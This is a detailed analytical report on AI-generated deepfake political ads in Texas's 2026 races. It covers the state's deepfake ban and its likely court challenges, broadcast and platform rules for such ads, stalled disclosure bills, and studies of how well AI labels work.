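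The 30-day window also helps Texas respond to the counter-speech argument. Courts prefer that candidates answer a lie rather than have the state punish it, but Justice Louis Brandeis, whom McClure quotes, applied that preference only when there is time to answer. A video released on the last weekend before an election leaves very little time. Texas could add that a denial is a weak answer to footage when viewers think they have seen the event themselves. California's expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to counteract.

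Texas could also distinguish *Alvarez*. Alvarez lied about himself, and anyone could check his claim against military records. A deceptive deepfake is fabricated evidence about another person, made using that person's face. Yeary's dissent would support treating this as a kind of fraud, since a fake Talarico who seems to speak for himself misleads viewers about the source of the words. No other judge joined that dissent, but its argument fits a deceptive video better than it fit Stafford's texts.

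### The best case against it

The strongest argument against the ban is that Texas has less restrictive options. It could adopt a disclosure rule that lets a campaign publish the same video with a label, or simply exempt labeled videos from the ban. Texas could answer that judges have ruled against labeling requirements too, but those in California and Hawaii required very large text. A court could strike them down and still find a short, readable label less burdensome than a criminal ban.

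Counter-speech is also more practical than the ban's defenders suggest. The ban covers the 30 days before an election, but candidates can respond to an ad within hours. Talarico and Goodwin both answered the September ads quickly, and reporters soon described the footage as AI-made. The 30-day window protects voters from last-minute fakes, but it also criminalizes campaign speech in the weeks when voters pay most attention to it. A ban limited to the last few days would much better fit the argument that candidates lack time to respond.

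The ban's gaps would weaken Texas's defense of it as well. The ban doesn't cover cloned audio or fake photographs, which can also fool voters, and it exempts federal candidates. Mendez held that treating speakers differently was a reason for strict scrutiny. Such gaps also make it harder for Texas to argue that preventing deceptive videos is a compelling need.

A campaign lawyer who makes a mistake, or a satirist who is prosecuted, could face up to a year in jail. Garcia thought criminal penalties made a content-based law especially dangerous, because the threat of a charge can silence people who would have won their case.

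The state might reply that a facial challenge should fail if a law has any plainly valid use, such as against a fake video of an election official announcing the wrong voting date. McClure recited a version of that test in *Stafford*, but he then struck down subsection (b) because it failed strict scrutiny, without looking for valid uses. If Texas courts take the same approach to the ban, they would probably strike it down because it has no materiality requirement and the state could require labels instead. The intent requirement gives the ban a real chance, and a court could reasonably uphold it on the narrow reading, but very few laws against political speech survive strict scrutiny.

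### The Hood County arrest

A case from Hood County shows why critics don't trust officials with such laws. In October 2025, local activist Kolton Krottinger allegedly posted a meme on the Facebook page Hood County Sheepdogs. It made it look as if another activist supported Monica Brown, a Granbury school board candidate. John Shirley, a county constable quoted by the Dallas Express, said the joke was that the woman "openly, loudly, and publicly hates" Brown.

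The sheriff's office arrested Krottinger on 5 November. He got out on a $10,000 bond that barred him from using social media, according to Texas Scorecard's *Citizen Arrested for a Meme Sues Hood County Officials*. Because his political activity is mostly online, that condition seriously restricted his speech before any court had considered whether he was guilty.

Krottinger was charged with online impersonation, a felony under section 33.07 of the Penal Code, not with violating the deepfake ban. The ban would not have applied because the meme was a made-up Facebook post, not a video. The criminal complaint accused him of acting "with the intent to defraud the general public". Jonathan Hullihan, a lawyer who criticized the arrest, told The Dallas Express that the page was clearly labeled as satire.

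The county later dropped the case, according to The Dallas Express' *Hood County Discharges Krottinger From Charges Over Satirical Meme*, though the sheriff's office defended the arrest in a statement on 3 December. The case is only indirect evidence about the deepfake ban, but it supports Garcia's point that an intent requirement may protect a defendant in court without preventing an arrest. An officer who doesn't recognize a joke, or who dislikes the person making it, can allege intent to deceive as easily as intent to defraud.

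Krottinger sued in federal court in January 2026. His complaint, *Krottinger v. Deeds* (2026), accuses Sheriff Roger Deeds of driving the investigation, arrest and prosecution. It also names the district attorney, a former deputy and the county. It claims violations of Krottinger's constitutional rights and of a federal law that protects journalists' materials from searches. No ruling on those claims is known as of early December 2026.

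## What broadcasters and platforms could do, and what they did

A television station generally has to run a candidate's ad unaltered, even if it contains a deepfake, while a social media platform may label the ad, refuse it or take it down. The September ads appeared online, so platforms could have taken any of these steps, but none is known to have acted against either ad.

### Where the ads ran

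Patrick posted his football ad on social media, and neither the San Antonio Current nor Leggio mentioned airtime.

The evidence on Paxton's "King James" is a little less clear. The ad ran on X and YouTube, and his campaign had little presence on television when it came out. In early September, The Texas Tribune put the campaign's general election ad spending at about $264,000, mostly on digital platforms, against $40.1 million for Talarico. *Paxton campaign makes first major ad buy in Senate race* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that the campaign launched its "first substantial broadcast ad buy" of the general election on 15 September. The buy, worth about $300,000 a week, covered Harlingen, Laredo and Corpus Christi. It consisted of two spots about the economy and did not include "King James". One spot promoted Paxton's tax plan, and the other placed Talarico in front of a gas pump.

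On the same day, Gore wrote that Paxton "is running" the AI ad, which could describe a paid placement or just a video on the campaign's accounts. Axios described AI campaign ads as "flooding the airwaves and social media", but it was describing the whole election. "King James" could still have had a small television placement. Stations must post records of political ad requests in an online public file, so Texas stations' files would show whether it did.

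Cost may explain the choice. Texas has 20 media markets, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune estimated that a statewide television ad cost $8 million a week. Posting a startling video on X costs almost nothing, and news coverage then shows it to people who do not follow the candidate.

### Why stations must run candidates' ads

Under Section 315(a) of the federal Communications Act, a broadcast station that lets a legally qualified candidate use its airtime has "no power of censorship" over what the candidate broadcasts. The station can't reject the candidate's ad for being false, cut a scene or make the candidate reword a line. It must also give rival candidates for the same office an equal opportunity to buy time.

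The rule applies to a "use" of the station, roughly an ad that includes the candidate's own recognizable voice or picture. Paxton appears on screen in "King James" to approve the message, so broadcasting it would have counted as his use. The synthetic Talarico would not have made it a use by Talarico, because an attack ad isn't a use by the candidate it attacks.

Section 315(a) doesn't by itself require a station to sell anyone time, but section 312(a)(7) requires commercial stations to give federal candidates "reasonable access". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, can revoke the license of a commercial station that willfully or repeatedly denies them that access. Paxton could therefore have insisted on buying a reasonable amount of time and used it to air "King James".

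Patrick had no such right because he was running for a state office, so a station could have declined to sell time in the lieutenant governor's race. But once it sold time to Goodwin, it would have owed Patrick an equal opportunity, and it could not have rejected the football ad for its content while accepting his ordinary ads. A station that wanted to avoid deepfakes would have had to refuse all advertising in the race.

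A station probably could not have refused the football ad in October for violating the Texas ban, because a federal rule against censorship overrides a state law that requires censorship. The ban poses little danger to stations because it covers only someone who also created the video.

In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court settled what happens when a candidate's broadcast defames someone. In 1956, A. C. Townley, a candidate for the US Senate in North Dakota, used his airtime to accuse the Farmers Union of conspiring to set up a communist state there. The station, WDAY, warned him that the speech might be libelous but broadcast it anyway because it thought federal law required it to. The Farmers Union sued both Townley and WDAY.

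All nine justices agreed that the station was not allowed to censor the speech, but they split five to four in holding that it was immune from the libel claim. Hugo Black, writing for the majority, thought it would be unfair to punish a station for words it had no power to remove. He also worried that a station allowed to cut possible libel would cut anything doubtful, since it could rarely check a claim in the middle of a campaign. The immunity covers only the station, so a candidate who defames an opponent on air can still be sued.

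Courts have applied the rule to footage that stations wanted to restrict. In *Becker v. FCC* (1996), a federal appeals court rejected an FCC decision that, to protect children, had let stations move a congressional candidate's graphic anti-abortion ads to late-night hours. If protecting children did not justify moving an ad, a station's concern about synthetic footage would be unlikely to justify refusing one.

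A station can still report in its news programs that an ad is fake, and it can probably run a neutral notice before political ads saying that candidates are responsible for what the ads say. A notice that singled out Paxton's ad as deceptive would be riskier. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring stations to announce when political ads contained AI-generated material. That would have dealt with this problem without letting stations reject ads.

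Those duties cover broadcasting and, in large part, cable systems' own advertising. Streaming services and websites have no equivalent duty to carry a candidate's ad. Paxton's South Texas spots were due to run on "broadcast, streaming and digital platforms". When a campaign buys all three, only the broadcasters are barred from censoring its ad.

### The same clip from two sponsors

Suppose a Dallas station receives two versions of the synthetic Talarico reading in mid-October. One comes from Paxton's campaign and ends with him saying he approves it. The other leaves Paxton out and comes from a super PAC, which can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate its ads with the candidate.

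The station has to treat the campaign's copy as a candidate's use. It can check that the ad names its sponsor and negotiate over when it runs, but it can't demand proof that Talarico gave the reading or require an AI label. If Talarico's lawyers write to say the footage is fake, the station can truthfully reply that it has no power to remove the ad. Talarico can sue Paxton over the ad, but he can't sue the station.

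None of this protection applies to the super PAC's copy. The station may refuse it, ask for evidence, require a label or run it unchanged. Because the station has a choice, it can also be liable for defamation. Under Texas law, a broadcaster is liable for someone else's defamatory statement only if it failed to take due care to prevent the broadcast. Talarico would also have to meet the stricter test for politicians who sue for defamation, which depends on what the station knew.

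This is why campaigns send stations letters about third-party ads. An advertising manager may not know that a video is synthetic, and a letter makes it harder for the station to claim ignorance later. Donald Trump's campaign went further in 2020 and sued WJFW, a small Wisconsin station, over a super PAC ad that joined separate audio clips so that he seemed to call the coronavirus a hoax.

A defamation claim over this clip would be weak, however, because the super PAC could argue that it was substantially true. Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, took a similar view of the National Republican Senatorial Committee's March deepfake, in which a synthetic Talarico reads his old posts. The Dallas Express quotes Chandler as saying the makers "are not falsifying what he said". That ad was digital, but stations could have refused it if the committee had offered it to them,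 because a party committee isn't a candidate.

Stations have a financial incentive to accept third-party deepfake ads. Candidates pay a discounted rate, so a super PAC pays more for the same 30 seconds. A station that rejects one of these ads gives up some of its most profitable advertising, and the super PAC can take the ad to a competitor.

The two sponsors are also harder to separate than the example suggests. According to Birenbaum, the buyer of the South Texas spots was Paxton Victory, a joint fundraising committee that included Paxton's campaign, the super PAC supporting him and other groups. The no-censorship rule concerns the candidate's use of the station. An ad that Paxton authorized and appeared in would therefore probably qualify even if a joint committee paid for it, though a station manager with only an hour to decide would want legal advice.

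### The surgeon ad

In August the American Principles Project, a conservative group, released an ad that opens with a young girl plucking petals from a flower in a field. She then lies in a hospital bed wearing an oxygen mask while a doctor tells her to "keep counting". The doctor turns out to be a synthetic Talarico, and a narrator says that "the trans industry preys on confused children". The ad imitates Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" commercial, which cut from a girl with a flower to a nuclear explosion.

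Raw Story's *'Jail time' calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) collected reactions from critics, including a journalist who thought people should be jailed for using an AI version of a candidate in an ad. The article names no station that carried the ad, despite the word "airs" in its headline. No Texas station is known to have run the ad, refused it, pulled it or asked for a label. It may have run only online.

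If the ad reached stations, they were free to reject it because it came from an outside group. Raw Story describes the group as acting "on behalf of" Paxton, but supporting a candidate does not make a group's ad the candidate's own. Stations would also have had a better reason for caution than with "King James". Talarico said in an 8 June interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors, as Tuquero reported, so an ad suggesting that he favored it would misstate his position. The group could answer that the scene was an obvious metaphor, which might well defeat a defamation claim. But a station needs no legal ground to reject a third-party ad and can do so simply because it finds the ad misleading.

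Stations in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had to make that kind of decision in the last days before the election. No Going Back PAC, an affiliate of the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc., was running an ad supporting Scott Perry, a Republican congressman. The ad made an unproven accusation of indecent exposure against his opponent, Janelle Stelson, and a debunked claim that she had hired an undocumented immigrant. Three stations, WHTM, WPMT and WGAL, said they were pulling it, although MAGA Inc.'s lawyers had written to station managers that the "ad is true and must remain in rotation".

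Federal broadcasting law did not require stations to run the ad, despite the lawyers' "must", because it was not Perry's own. A contract for the airtime might have, but such contracts commonly let a station reject material. A fourth station, Sinclair's WHP, reportedly kept running the ad. FTVLive's *Sinclair Station Continues with Attack Ad* (2026) attributes this to unnamed "market insiders", which is thin evidence, and the site's suggestion that WHP was favoring Republicans is speculation. WGAL was in an awkward position because Stelson used to be one of its anchors.

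Nobody reported that the Harrisburg ad used AI, but it is still a useful comparison for the surgeon ad because the law on third-party ads is the same however the sponsor made the footage. It also shows that even within one television market, some stations can refuse an ad while others air it. To keep a third-party deepfake off the air across Texas, Talarico's lawyers would have had to persuade stations in up to 20 markets.

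Raw Story's *MAGA PAC quietly yanks Talarico attack ad after reporter scrutinizes claims* (2026) reports that outside groups spent $37 million between 6 September and 1 October on conventional ads linking Talarico to transgender issues, including roughly $30 million in broadcast spending by Texas PAC, a super PAC created by the Senate Republican leadership. PolitiFact had rated as false one widely run claim in the campaign, that Talarico backed taxpayer-funded "sex changes on kids", but no Texas station is known to have pulled an ad over it. If stations let a false claim run after a published fact-check, there is little reason to expect that they would have been stricter about an AI-generated surgeon.

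A candidate's own ad usually comes off the air only when the candidate withdraws it. In late October, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, pulled an attack ad featuring the estranged mother of his opponent, Amy Acton. Scripps News' *Ramaswamy pulls controversial ad featuring opponent Acton's estranged mother* (2026) reported a backlash from both parties and from community leaders. Public pressure led Ramaswamy to pull the ad. A complaint to a station could not have removed it, because any broadcaster carrying it would have had no power to drop it for being cruel.

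### What the platforms' rules required

Section 230 limits platforms' liability and also protects many of their decisions to remove users' posts. Texas tried to limit that freedom in 2021 with House Bill 20, which would stop the largest social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. Paxton defended the law in court as attorney general. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts, but its majority wrote that Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying the law to platforms' main feeds. Even if the law did apply, a platform could argue that a rule against undisclosed fakes doesn't depend on viewpoint, because it would also cover a fake of Paxton.

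Meta and Google adopted their AI rules for political ads before the 2024 election, and neither is known to have withdrawn them by autumn 2026. Meta, Google and X apply different rules to ordinary posts.

| Platform | Paid political ads | Ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | The advertiser must disclose realistic AI-made or altered footage of a real person saying or doing something they did not. Meta adds a notice and can reject an ad that lacks the disclosure. | Users must disclose realistic AI-made video. Meta adds an "AI info" label, and generally removes a fake only if it breaks another rule, such as the one against voter interference. |
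| Google (including YouTube) | Verified election advertisers must prominently disclose synthetic content that makes real people or events look authentic when they are not. Google generates the label itself for some ad formats. | YouTube creators must disclose realistic altered or synthetic content. YouTube adds a label, which is more prominent on subjects such as elections. |
| X | Political advertisers need approval and may not mislead people about how to vote. X is not known to have a separate AI disclosure rule for political ads. | X prohibits deceptive synthetic media that is likely to cause serious confusion or harm. It can label or remove a post, and users can add community notes. |

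Meta's and Google's advertising rules are much broader than the Texas ban. They apply all year, cover federal candidates, and don't depend on the maker's intent. If Paxton's campaign paid to promote "King James" on YouTube in September, Google's rule required a disclosure. If the campaign only uploaded the ad to its channel, YouTube's rule for creators also required one. A parody argument would not help much under either rule, because the test is whether the footage looks real. Patrick's football ad would be in a similar position.

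An advertiser who hides the use of AI risks losing the ad and, for repeated violations, perhaps the account, which is much milder than a criminal charge. The companies rely heavily on advertisers and users to disclose AI-made material, though they can check some of it themselves because certain AI generators leave hidden marks in their output. On 9 June Governor Greg Abbott posted an image of what appeared to be a female Talarico, and Google's Gemini identified "most or all" of it as made or edited with Google AI. Tuquero reported that result but did not report any action by a platform.

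X's rule is the hardest to apply because it depends on how much confusion or harm a post is likely to cause. An ad that most viewers recognize as a joke would probably pass. A realistic fake of a candidate reading scripture is harder to judge, and the rule gives X wide discretion. X's owner, Elon Musk, also opposed Talarico in the Senate race. By early September, his America PAC had spent $1.4 million against Talarico on digital media and printing, according to The Texas Tribune. There is no evidence that this affected X's decisions about any Talarico deepfake, but it gave Talarico's supporters a reason to distrust those decisions.

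### What happened to the ads online

The clearest platform response was X's community note on the Senate committee's March deepfake, which the Washington Examiner described as a digital ad. Contributors propose and rate these short corrections, and X publishes one when enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to the Dallas Express, the note read "The video is AI-generated (deepfake), not Talarico speaking" and added that the ad used his real past statements and carried a disclosure watermark.

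An "experimental AI contributor" had proposed the note, according to its disclaimer. The note's warning about the AI footage was accurate and probably easier to read than the committee's own faint label. The quoted portion doesn't mention the remarks the committee had made up, so a viewer who read it could have thought that every word in the ad was Talarico's.

A community note appears only after people have rated it, and many viewers may have seen the post by then. The note also does not follow the video to other platforms. No community note on either September ad was reported.

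Citizens for Sanity, the conservative nonprofit behind the video of Talarico singing in a dress, posted six AI-generated ads about him over several days in June. In another, he stood in the street as a disheveled preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary" around his neck while a woman hurried three children past. A third showed him rolling out a mat at the border fence while tattooed men with guns cheered. It drew on his remark that the border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door", but left out the lock.

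The group spent a six-figure sum on the campaign featuring the singing ad, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). The AI ads received roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, a figure Tuquero took from Meta's public ad library. An impression is one display of an ad, so fewer people probably saw them. Because these were paid ads, Meta's disclosure rule applied to any that looked realistic, and Tuquero called the synthetic Talarico lifelike. It is not reported whether Meta's notice appeared on them.

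Most of the six were still on the group's X profile on 22 June, which implies that at least one was gone, but nobody has reported who took it down or why. No platform is known to have removed any of them. Removal would have been surprising under Meta's rules, which call for disclosure and allow properly labeled deepfakes of candidates.

One attack on Talarico disappeared from Meta's platforms within hours of a reporter's questions, but it was not a deepfake that Meta had caught. Texas PAC launched the digital-only ad on 29 September. In it, a woman introduced as "Miriam, a mom of five" claimed that Talarico supported jailing parents who refused to let their children have gender-transition surgery. The newsletter Popular Information found the ad in Meta's library and traced the claim to an old newspaper article about a bill on whether judges in custody cases could consider a parent's stance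 on a child's gender identity. Talarico had opposed that bill, which had nothing to do with surgery or prison.

Raw Story calls the ad "fabricated". Its claim was false, but the woman in it was a real person, Miriam Evans, a Republican activist from the Dallas area, and no report says that the ad used AI. Meta's AI rule would not have applied, because a disclosure rule for synthetic footage does not cover a real person reading a false script. A journalist's questions, rather than any rule, led to the ad's withdrawal. Raw Story attributes the withdrawal to Texas PAC, which did not comment, and reports no action by Meta.

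Patrick's campaign deleted his AI videos of Goodwin from X after she complained to the sheriff. X is not known to have removed or labeled the videos, or to have answered a request to do so. Neither Goodwin nor Talarico is known to have asked a platform to act.

There is no report that X or YouTube labeled, restricted or removed "King James". The Advocate, which embedded the YouTube copy, mentioned no label. But YouTube puts some of its AI labels in the description below a video, where a journalist watching an embedded copy would not see them.

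## Disclosure bills in Texas and what labels do

In 2026 Meta and Google required political advertisers to label realistic synthetic footage, but Texas law did not. In 2025 the Texas House had passed a bill requiring labels and the Senate had passed a bill widening the state's ban on election deepfakes, but neither became law.

### How a disclosure rule differs from a ban

A disclosure rule lets a campaign publish a deceptive video as long as it tells viewers that the scene is not real. Adding such a label does not automatically make the video legal under the Texas ban.

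A prosecutor has less to prove under a disclosure rule than under the ban, which requires evidence of what the video's makers wanted people to believe. A typical disclosure rule requires proof that the footage shows something that did not happen, that the accused knew this, and that the ad had no label. Allen Blakemore could still call Patrick's football ad an obvious parody, but that would be a defense only if the rule exempted parody.

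The ban and a disclosure rule also leave different ads legal. The ban lets a campaign run unlabeled AI satire up to election day, while a disclosure rule lets it run a lifelike, damaging fake on the last weekend before the election as long as the ad carries a label, which many viewers may miss.

### Dade Phelan's bill

The disclosure bill that got furthest came from Dade Phelan, the former House speaker who was the target of the doctored Pelosi mailer in 2024. As Phelan first filed it, the bill applied to any person. The version the House passed, Phelan's *H.B. No. 366*, covered only:

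- candidates, officeholders and political committees
- anyone who spent more than $100 on political advertising in a reporting period, not counting basic costs such as hardware and bandwidth
- anyone who took payment to publish the ad

The bill joins the three groups with "or", so a candidate would have needed a label even on an ad that cost nothing. Somebody who was not running for office and posted a meme for free would not have needed one. Press reports instead described the $100 threshold as an extra condition for candidates.

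The label requirement applied to images, audio and video of a candidate's or officeholder's "appearance, speech, or conduct that did not occur in reality", whether or not the maker used AI. Changes to brightness, color and other superficial qualities did not require a label. A prosecutor had to prove that the accused acted knowingly and with intent to influence an election, but not that they intended to deceive. The bill was not limited to a set period before an election, and it had no exception for satire. Platforms and broadcasters were not liable for other people's ads.

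The bill would have required the Texas Ethics Commission to set the label's font, size and color and to keep the label consistent with other disclosures on political ads. That might have avoided the oversized text that judges objected to in California and Hawaii.

Phelan saw in his own 2024 primary that fake ads can also make voters doubt true ones. Donald Trump had endorsed his opponent, but The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that some voters told Phelan they didn't believe it, having seen so many false ads. Labels could help if nearly every campaign used them, because voters would then have more reason to trust an ad without one. But if many campaigns ignored the rule, a missing label could make a fake look genuine.

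Hardline conservatives fought the bill, saying it policed speech and could let the state jail people over silly memes. Andy Hopper, a Republican from Decatur, said voters were already informed and that government should not act as a "nanny state police force". Phelan replied that his bill was "nothing different" from the existing requirement to disclose who paid for a political ad.

But leaving out the sponsor's name carries a civil penalty, while leaving out Phelan's label would have been a Class A misdemeanor, like violating the ban. The objection about memes was weaker after the House narrowed the bill, but a hobbyist who spent $101 promoting them would still have risked prosecution. Legislators could have answered most of this criticism by making the penalty civil.

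The House approved the bill 102 to 40 on 30 April 2025. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* is the Senate receiving the bill from the House. According to the Dallas Observer, it was never assigned to a Senate committee. Patrick, as lieutenant governor, made those assignments.

Patrick is not known to have explained why the bill stalled. The newspaper pointed to his bad relationship with Phelan, which stems partly from the House's impeachment of Paxton in 2023, but said this might be a coincidence. Nothing suggests that Patrick was thinking of his own future ads, but he would have had to label the football ad if he had let the bill advance and it had become law.

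A House member tried again in a special session that summer. Open States' *HB 142* lists a bill with the same caption as Phelan's, filed on 21 July 2025, with no later action.

### The Senate's own bill

Press accounts differ on what the Senate did in 2025. The Texas Tribune wrote during the 2026 primary that a disclosure bill had passed the House and stalled in the Senate. Digital Watch said both chambers had passed "versions of the legislation". Both accounts are right about the votes, but the chambers passed quite different bills.

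The Texas Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) records that Senate Bill 893 passed 30 to 0 on 24 March, with one senator absent. Bryan Hughes, who wrote the 2019 ban, voted for it. The bill's sponsors were Nathan Johnson, a Dallas Democrat, and Lois Kolkhorst, a Brenham Republican.

Johnson and Kolkhorst's *S.B. No. 893* would have widened the ban instead of adding a disclosure rule. It would have removed the 30-day window and extended the ban to cloned audio and altered images. It would also have covered anyone who "causes to be created" a deepfake, so a prosecution would not have depended on whether a candidate or a consultant made the video. A person shown in an illegal deepfake could have asked a court for an injunction, which the current ban does not allow for.

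These changes would have filled several gaps that earlier cases had exposed. The ban would have covered robocalls like the fake Biden call in New Hampshire and mailers like the one with the Pelosi hug. The definition of an altered image included changes to someone's physical appearance, which would have helped Sylvester Turner's complaint that Tony Buzbee's ad had widened his nose. In each case, a prosecutor would still have had to prove an intent to deceive.

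The bill excluded any video that "a reasonable viewer would understand to be a satirical representation". A campaign could therefore have defended a parody by showing that a reasonable viewer would see it as satire, rather than relying only on its makers' intent. Johnson added the exclusion on the Senate floor, along with the provisions on audio and injunctions.

The bill made altered images a lesser offense than deepfake video or audio, and a clear label was a complete defense only for the images. A campaign that labeled a deepfake video would still have had to argue that the label showed it did not intend to deceive.

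The Senate's wider ban reached the House the next day but never got a vote there. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Elections Committee on 9 April. The Senate never took up the House's labeling bill.

### Five other attempts

Johnson had tried before with *S.B. No. 1044* in 2023, which would have extended the ban's window from 30 days to 90 and added altered images, but not audio. The Senate passed it 31 to 0 on 20 April 2023, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. It went to the House Elections Committee eight days later and died there. The Senate had now voted unanimously for a stronger ban twice, and both bills had died in that committee.

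Talarico filed his own bill, *H.B. No. 2795*, in the 2025 session. It used much of the wording of Johnson's 2023 bill and kept the requirement of an intent to deceive, but removed the time window. As in Johnson's bills, a label was a defense for altered images but not for video. BillTrack50 lists no action after the bill went to the House Elections Committee on 19 March.

Mary González, a Democrat from El Paso, filed two bills on 12 November 2024. Her *H.B. No. 401* deleted the words "within 30 days of an election". Her *H.B. No. 556* kept the 30-day window but extended the ban to images, audio, radio broadcasts and written text. The Elections Committee heard both on 3 April 2025 and left them pending, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 401* and Grassroots Priorities' *HB556*.

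HB 556 was drafted much too broadly. It dropped the requirement that the material show a real person doing something that never happened. It instead covered anything made with AI "or other computer software" with an intent to deceive, which could have included a misleading flyer typed in a word processor.

*S.B. No. 228*, by Royce West, a Dallas Democrat, would have banned political ads that used generative AI to create a realistic but false depiction of a candidate or officeholder. The depiction had to give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding" than the unaltered original would have. The bill did not require an intent to deceive and had no time window or exception for labeled ads. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2025) shows no action on it after 3 February 2025.

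Before the session began, the free-speech group FIRE criticized the last two of these bills. FIRE's *Texas legislators file unconstitutional bills to prohibit use of AI* argued that HB 556 could hardly survive a court challenge after *Stafford*, the 2024 ruling that struck down the neighbouring offence, and that Texas already had laws against forgery, fraud and defamation.

FIRE's main example was Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia congresswoman who addressed the House in an AI-generated version of her own voice after a brain disease weakened her natural one. FIRE thought using this voice in a Texas campaign ad would probably be a crime under the new bills, but that seems unlikely. HB 556 required an intent to deceive, which Wexton did not have, and SB 228 required a change in what listeners understood about her, which the voice did not cause. FIRE's broader point, that a prosecutor could use such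 loosely worded bills against an opponent's ordinary campaign material, was much stronger.

### How the bills would have applied to the September ads

Section 251.006 excludes federal candidates from the part of the Election Code that all of these bills would have amended, so none of them, including the one Talarico filed, would have applied to Paxton.

The last column of the table is therefore for a hypothetical case in which a candidate for state office released "King James" on the same day. The table shows how each bill would apply if it were law and neither ad had an AI label.

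| Bill | Patrick's football ad | Paxton's "King James" | The same ad from a state candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1044: 90-day window | Probably not covered, because it looks like parody | Not covered | Arguable; depends on intent |
| HB 366: label required | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 893: wider ban, no window | Not covered, because of the satire exclusion | Not covered | Arguable; depends on intent and the satire exclusion |
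| HB 2795: no window | Probably not covered, because it looks like parody | Not covered | Arguable; depends on intent |
| HB 401: no window | Probably not covered, because it looks like parody | Not covered | Arguable; depends on intent |
| HB 556: more media, 30-day window | Not covered; released too early | Not covered | Not covered; released too early |
| SB 228: ban on realistic AI fakes | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable |

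Phelan's bill is the only one that clearly covers Patrick's ad. Removing the time window would have defeated Blakemore's argument about timing but not his stronger argument, about parody. A disclosure rule avoids both arguments. Critics could reply that such a rule makes a campaign put a warning on a joke about taxing happiness, the same objection Judge Mendez made to California's labels.

SB 228 is hard to apply to either ad because it requires a comparison with an "unaltered, original version". That test suits a doctored recording, but a video that AI generates from scratch has no original. A defendant could also argue that "King James" did not give viewers a fundamentally different idea of Talarico's views, because he had made several of the remarks in it.

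Legislators could extend a disclosure rule to federal candidates by amending section 251.006, but federal law might displace it. The Federal Election Commission concluded that federal law displaced New Hampshire's push-poll disclosures. A Texas label rule might be easier to defend under the First Amendment than the ban, but harder to apply in a Senate race.

### The response to the ads and the 2027 session

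Goodwin responded to the ads by accusing Patrick of a crime, and Talarico promised not to use AI in his own ads. Neither proposed a disclosure rule in response. Johnson had called for stronger rules before September. According to Digital Watch's summary of his view, voters should base their decisions on accurate information. Other lawmakers replied that many AI ads are satire, which the First Amendment protects.

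In late October, experts told Shamy that the law was not keeping pace. Amy Kristin Sanders, a professor of media law at Penn State, said synthetic ads mess with "people's traditional sense of what they can trust". Vinny Minchillo, a Republican admaker, described less dramatic uses of AI, such as creating a transition between two shots or making a still picture move. Phelan's bill might have required a label even for an animated still of a candidate, because the added movement is arguably conduct that never occurred.

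Legislators filed more than 1,200 bills on 9 November, the first day of filing for the 2027 session, according to *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* (Ardary, 2026). None of the bills filed by early December is known to address deepfakes in campaign ads.

Starting in January, Democrats will run the House while Republicans keep the Senate, Cobler (2026) reports in *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*. Goodwin will replace Patrick as the Senate's presiding officer, so a disclosure bill would no longer depend on him for a committee assignment. But the power to assign bills to committees comes from the Senate's own rules, which the Republican majority can change, and the bill would still need Republican votes.

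The state's general AI law, HB 149, does not fill the gap. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and restricts developers and deployers of AI systems. The Austin Chronicle concluded that a campaign using AI to make an ad is an end user, not a deployer, which seems right. Only the attorney general, who in 2026 was Paxton, can enforce the law.

### What experiments show about labels

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) tested labels on misleading AI-made images with 7,579 Americans across two experiments. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label made people less likely to believe the accompanying claim. Labels that mentioned only AI did little to change whether people said they would engage with the post, while warnings about misleading content had more effect.

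The wording of a disclosure rule therefore matters. Phelan's bill required a notice that the footage "did not occur in reality", which is closer to a warning than "AI generated" is. Viewers most need to know whether the event happened, and "AI generated" doesn't settle that, because a campaign can also use AI to touch up footage of a real event.

A deepfake may still influence viewers who have been clearly warned that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. People watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or moral transgression, and some first received an explicit warning that it was fake. Most warned participants still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The samples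 were small, and the researchers could not rule out that the task's framing affected the answers. Still, their warning was much plainer than the labels on most campaign ads.

A label may also do little to weaken an ad's argument. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. This result applies only partly to deepfakes, because footage depends on being real more than a written argument depends on who wrote it. Still, it suggests that a label on "King James" could have corrected the belief that Talarico gave the reading without changing viewers' opinion of his religious views.

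Labels can hurt the candidate who uses them. In a 2024 online experiment at New York University, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues showed people ads for fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. The disclaimers lowered viewers' opinions of the candidate behind the ad, including when it was an attack ad. That gives campaigns a reason to leave labels off when the law doesn't require them, and a disclosure rule could therefore discourage some AI ads.

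Participants in an experiment usually pay more attention than someone scrolling through a phone, so these studies probably overstate the effect a small label would have in a real campaign. Even Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, at first missed the label on the Senate committee's Talarico deepfake.

Voluntary labels also don't always appear where viewers need them. In December 2025, Jasmine Crockett shared a cartoon of herself as a baby accusing a baby Trump of rigging Texas elections. The Texas Tribune found that it carried the notice "Altered or synthetic content" on YouTube. Cornyn's far more realistic Pomeranian ad had no such notice.

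### How many voters were fooled

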